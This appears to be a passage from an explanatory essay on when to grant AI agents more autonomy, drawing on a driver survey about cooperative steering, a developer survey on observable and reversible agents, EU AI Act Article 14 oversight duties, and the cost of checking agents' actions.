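Some cars with partial automation switch off their automatic steering when the driver turns the wheel slightly. Others keep assisting while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane, which engineers call cooperative steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used a system from Ford or Nissan, which allowed cooperative steering, or from General Motors or Tesla, which did not.

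The owners watched videos of a car passing a pickup truck with a trailer that was touching the lane line. Owners whose cars had cooperative steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free, and 48% less likely when the truck had been weaving. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about driving hands-free, so cooperative steering may matter mainly when drivers sense trouble. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers may hesitate to step in if they have to reactivate the system each time.

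IIHS asked people what they would do and did not observe them driving. Owners of different brands may also differ in other ways. An agent that abandons its task whenever the user corrects a detail could discourage corrections for the same reason, but a survey of drivers can't establish that.

### What developers want before they let go

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and analysed 175 answers. Most (66%) asked for more reliable agents, and 59% asked for at least one of three other things: that agents be observable, so people can see what they do and why (35%); bounded, so they stay within firm limits (34%); or reversible, so people can undo mistakes (19%). One developer would give an agent much more freedom if it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure."

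These requests closely match the quantities in the cost-of-checking rule. More reliable agents fail less often, failures are easier to notice in observable agents, and limits and undo functions reduce the loss from each failure. An owner can often add limits and backups in an afternoon, whereas showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes thousands of checked tasks. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

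### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it.

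Those duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that sorts one person's email would not normally count as high-risk.

Awareness of automation bias is a minimal requirement, and it may not prevent the bias. The Berlin students all knew that AFIRA could be wrong, and some still accepted its wrong diagnosis. A company would have to measure how many errors its overseers catch, for example by planting some, to know whether they can do what Article 14 expects.

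### The cost of strict thresholds

Strict thresholds can do harm by delaying useful systems. By Waymo's own comparison, its driverless cars have had about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, or roughly 840 fewer over 271 million miles. If regulators had required a person in every car until Waymo proved a low death rate, the company would probably never have driven most of those miles, because a fleet with paid drivers costs far more to run.

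The tolerable error rate for an automated system should depend on the alternative. When people already do a job and make mistakes at it, the system only has to do better than they do, and demanding near perfection can leave everyone worse off. When errors are minor and reversible, a short supervised trial is enough anyway, such as watching an email agent apply 30 labels.

An agent still does its work under supervision, so an owner who waits to give it more autonomy usually loses only the time spent checking. That loss is more serious when checking takes nearly as long as the task itself. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. Owners who can't keep up can limit the damage an agent can do and audit a sample of its work, instead of pretending to read everything.

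When a failure would be expensive and permanent, it is usually better to wait before handing over autonomy. At 20 cents a check, approving 50 permanent deletions a day costs the owner $10, so five years of approvals cost less than one $20,000 mistake.
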